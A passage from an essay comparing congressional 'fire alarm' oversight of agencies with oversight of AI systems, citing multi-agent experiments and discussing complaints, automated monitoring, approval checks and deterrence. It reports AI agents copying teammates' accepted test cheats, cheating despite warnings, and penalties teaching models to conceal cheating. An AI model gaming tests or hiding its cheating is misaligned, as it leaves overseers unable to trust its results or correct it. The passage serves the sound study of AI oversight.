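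The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. That doesn't prove it would always behave this way. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would report a teammate to a person, but there is a little evidence from elsewhere. Vaid cites a case study in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop one swarm that misbehaved in 2026. It suggests that the agents who saw the misconduct may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

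Warnings between agents can reduce cheating if they come before a cheat has been accepted. When the team record contained one cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat not marked as accepted, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

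### How far an AI system resembles an agency

Much of the theory of fire alarms applies to AI systems too, because users and developers, like legislators, can't watch everything and have to decide which complaints to believe. But AI systems differ from agencies in ways that affect how well alarms work.

Some officials in an agency may object to an improper order or tell a journalist about it. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, points out that a government that wants to turn an agency against its opponents has to persuade many officials, any of whom might leak the plan. If one AI system does their work, there are fewer people to persuade and fewer potential whistleblowers.

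Copies of a model also share its faults. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one of these models can affect a large part of the economy at once. But a complaint about one copy is evidence about all of them, and the developer can correct them together. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a police department has to change the habits of thousands of officers.

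A slow response to complaints does more damage when so many people use the same model. Suppose a fault harms 1 in every 1,000 users each day, and 1 in 100 of the people harmed complains. A product with 1,000 users will get its first complaint after about 100 days, and one with a million users will get it in about two and a half hours. In both cases, the fault will already have harmed about 100 people. But if the developer then takes three days to fix it, the fault will harm 3 more users of the small product and 3,000 more users of the large one.

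Some actions happen too fast for complaints to help. An AI agent can send a payment, delete a record and email a customer before anyone reads about the first mistake. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a check just before actions that are hard to undo. Asking for approval at every step would work less well, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests.

Patrols are much cheaper with AI agents, because computers can record everything an agent does and other AI systems can review the records. In the example of the 100 decisions, a random inspection cost Congress 2 but was worth 0.5 on average (a 5% chance of a correction worth 10). If automated review brings the cost below 0.5, it makes sense to inspect every decision, whether or not anyone complains.

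Automated review is less reliable than the perfect inspections in that example. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers use quick checks while a system is running, slower checks on suspicious cases and periodic reviews of stored records. These checks can produce more alerts than staff can handle, and they miss harms that don't appear in the records. A record of a conversation may contain a chatbot's bad advice without showing that the user later acted on it, so someone who knows what happened next still has to complain.

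The comparison between agencies and AI models is most doubtful on sanctions. Fear of Congress can make an agency comply, but a model has no budget or career to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it after it misbehaves, but that prospect doesn't necessarily deter it.

Vaid's experiments provide a little evidence on deterrence. In one, 96% of agents copied a teammate's cheat when the record showed that it had been accepted, but only 68% did so when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The agents may have responded to the penalty, or just to the news that the cheat had failed. Penalties during training can also teach a model to conceal its cheating, according to earlier research that Vaid cites.

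The developer is easier to deter, because it can lose customers, money and its reputation. So for now, complaints about a model will probably do the most good when they reach a developer that would suffer from ignoring them.
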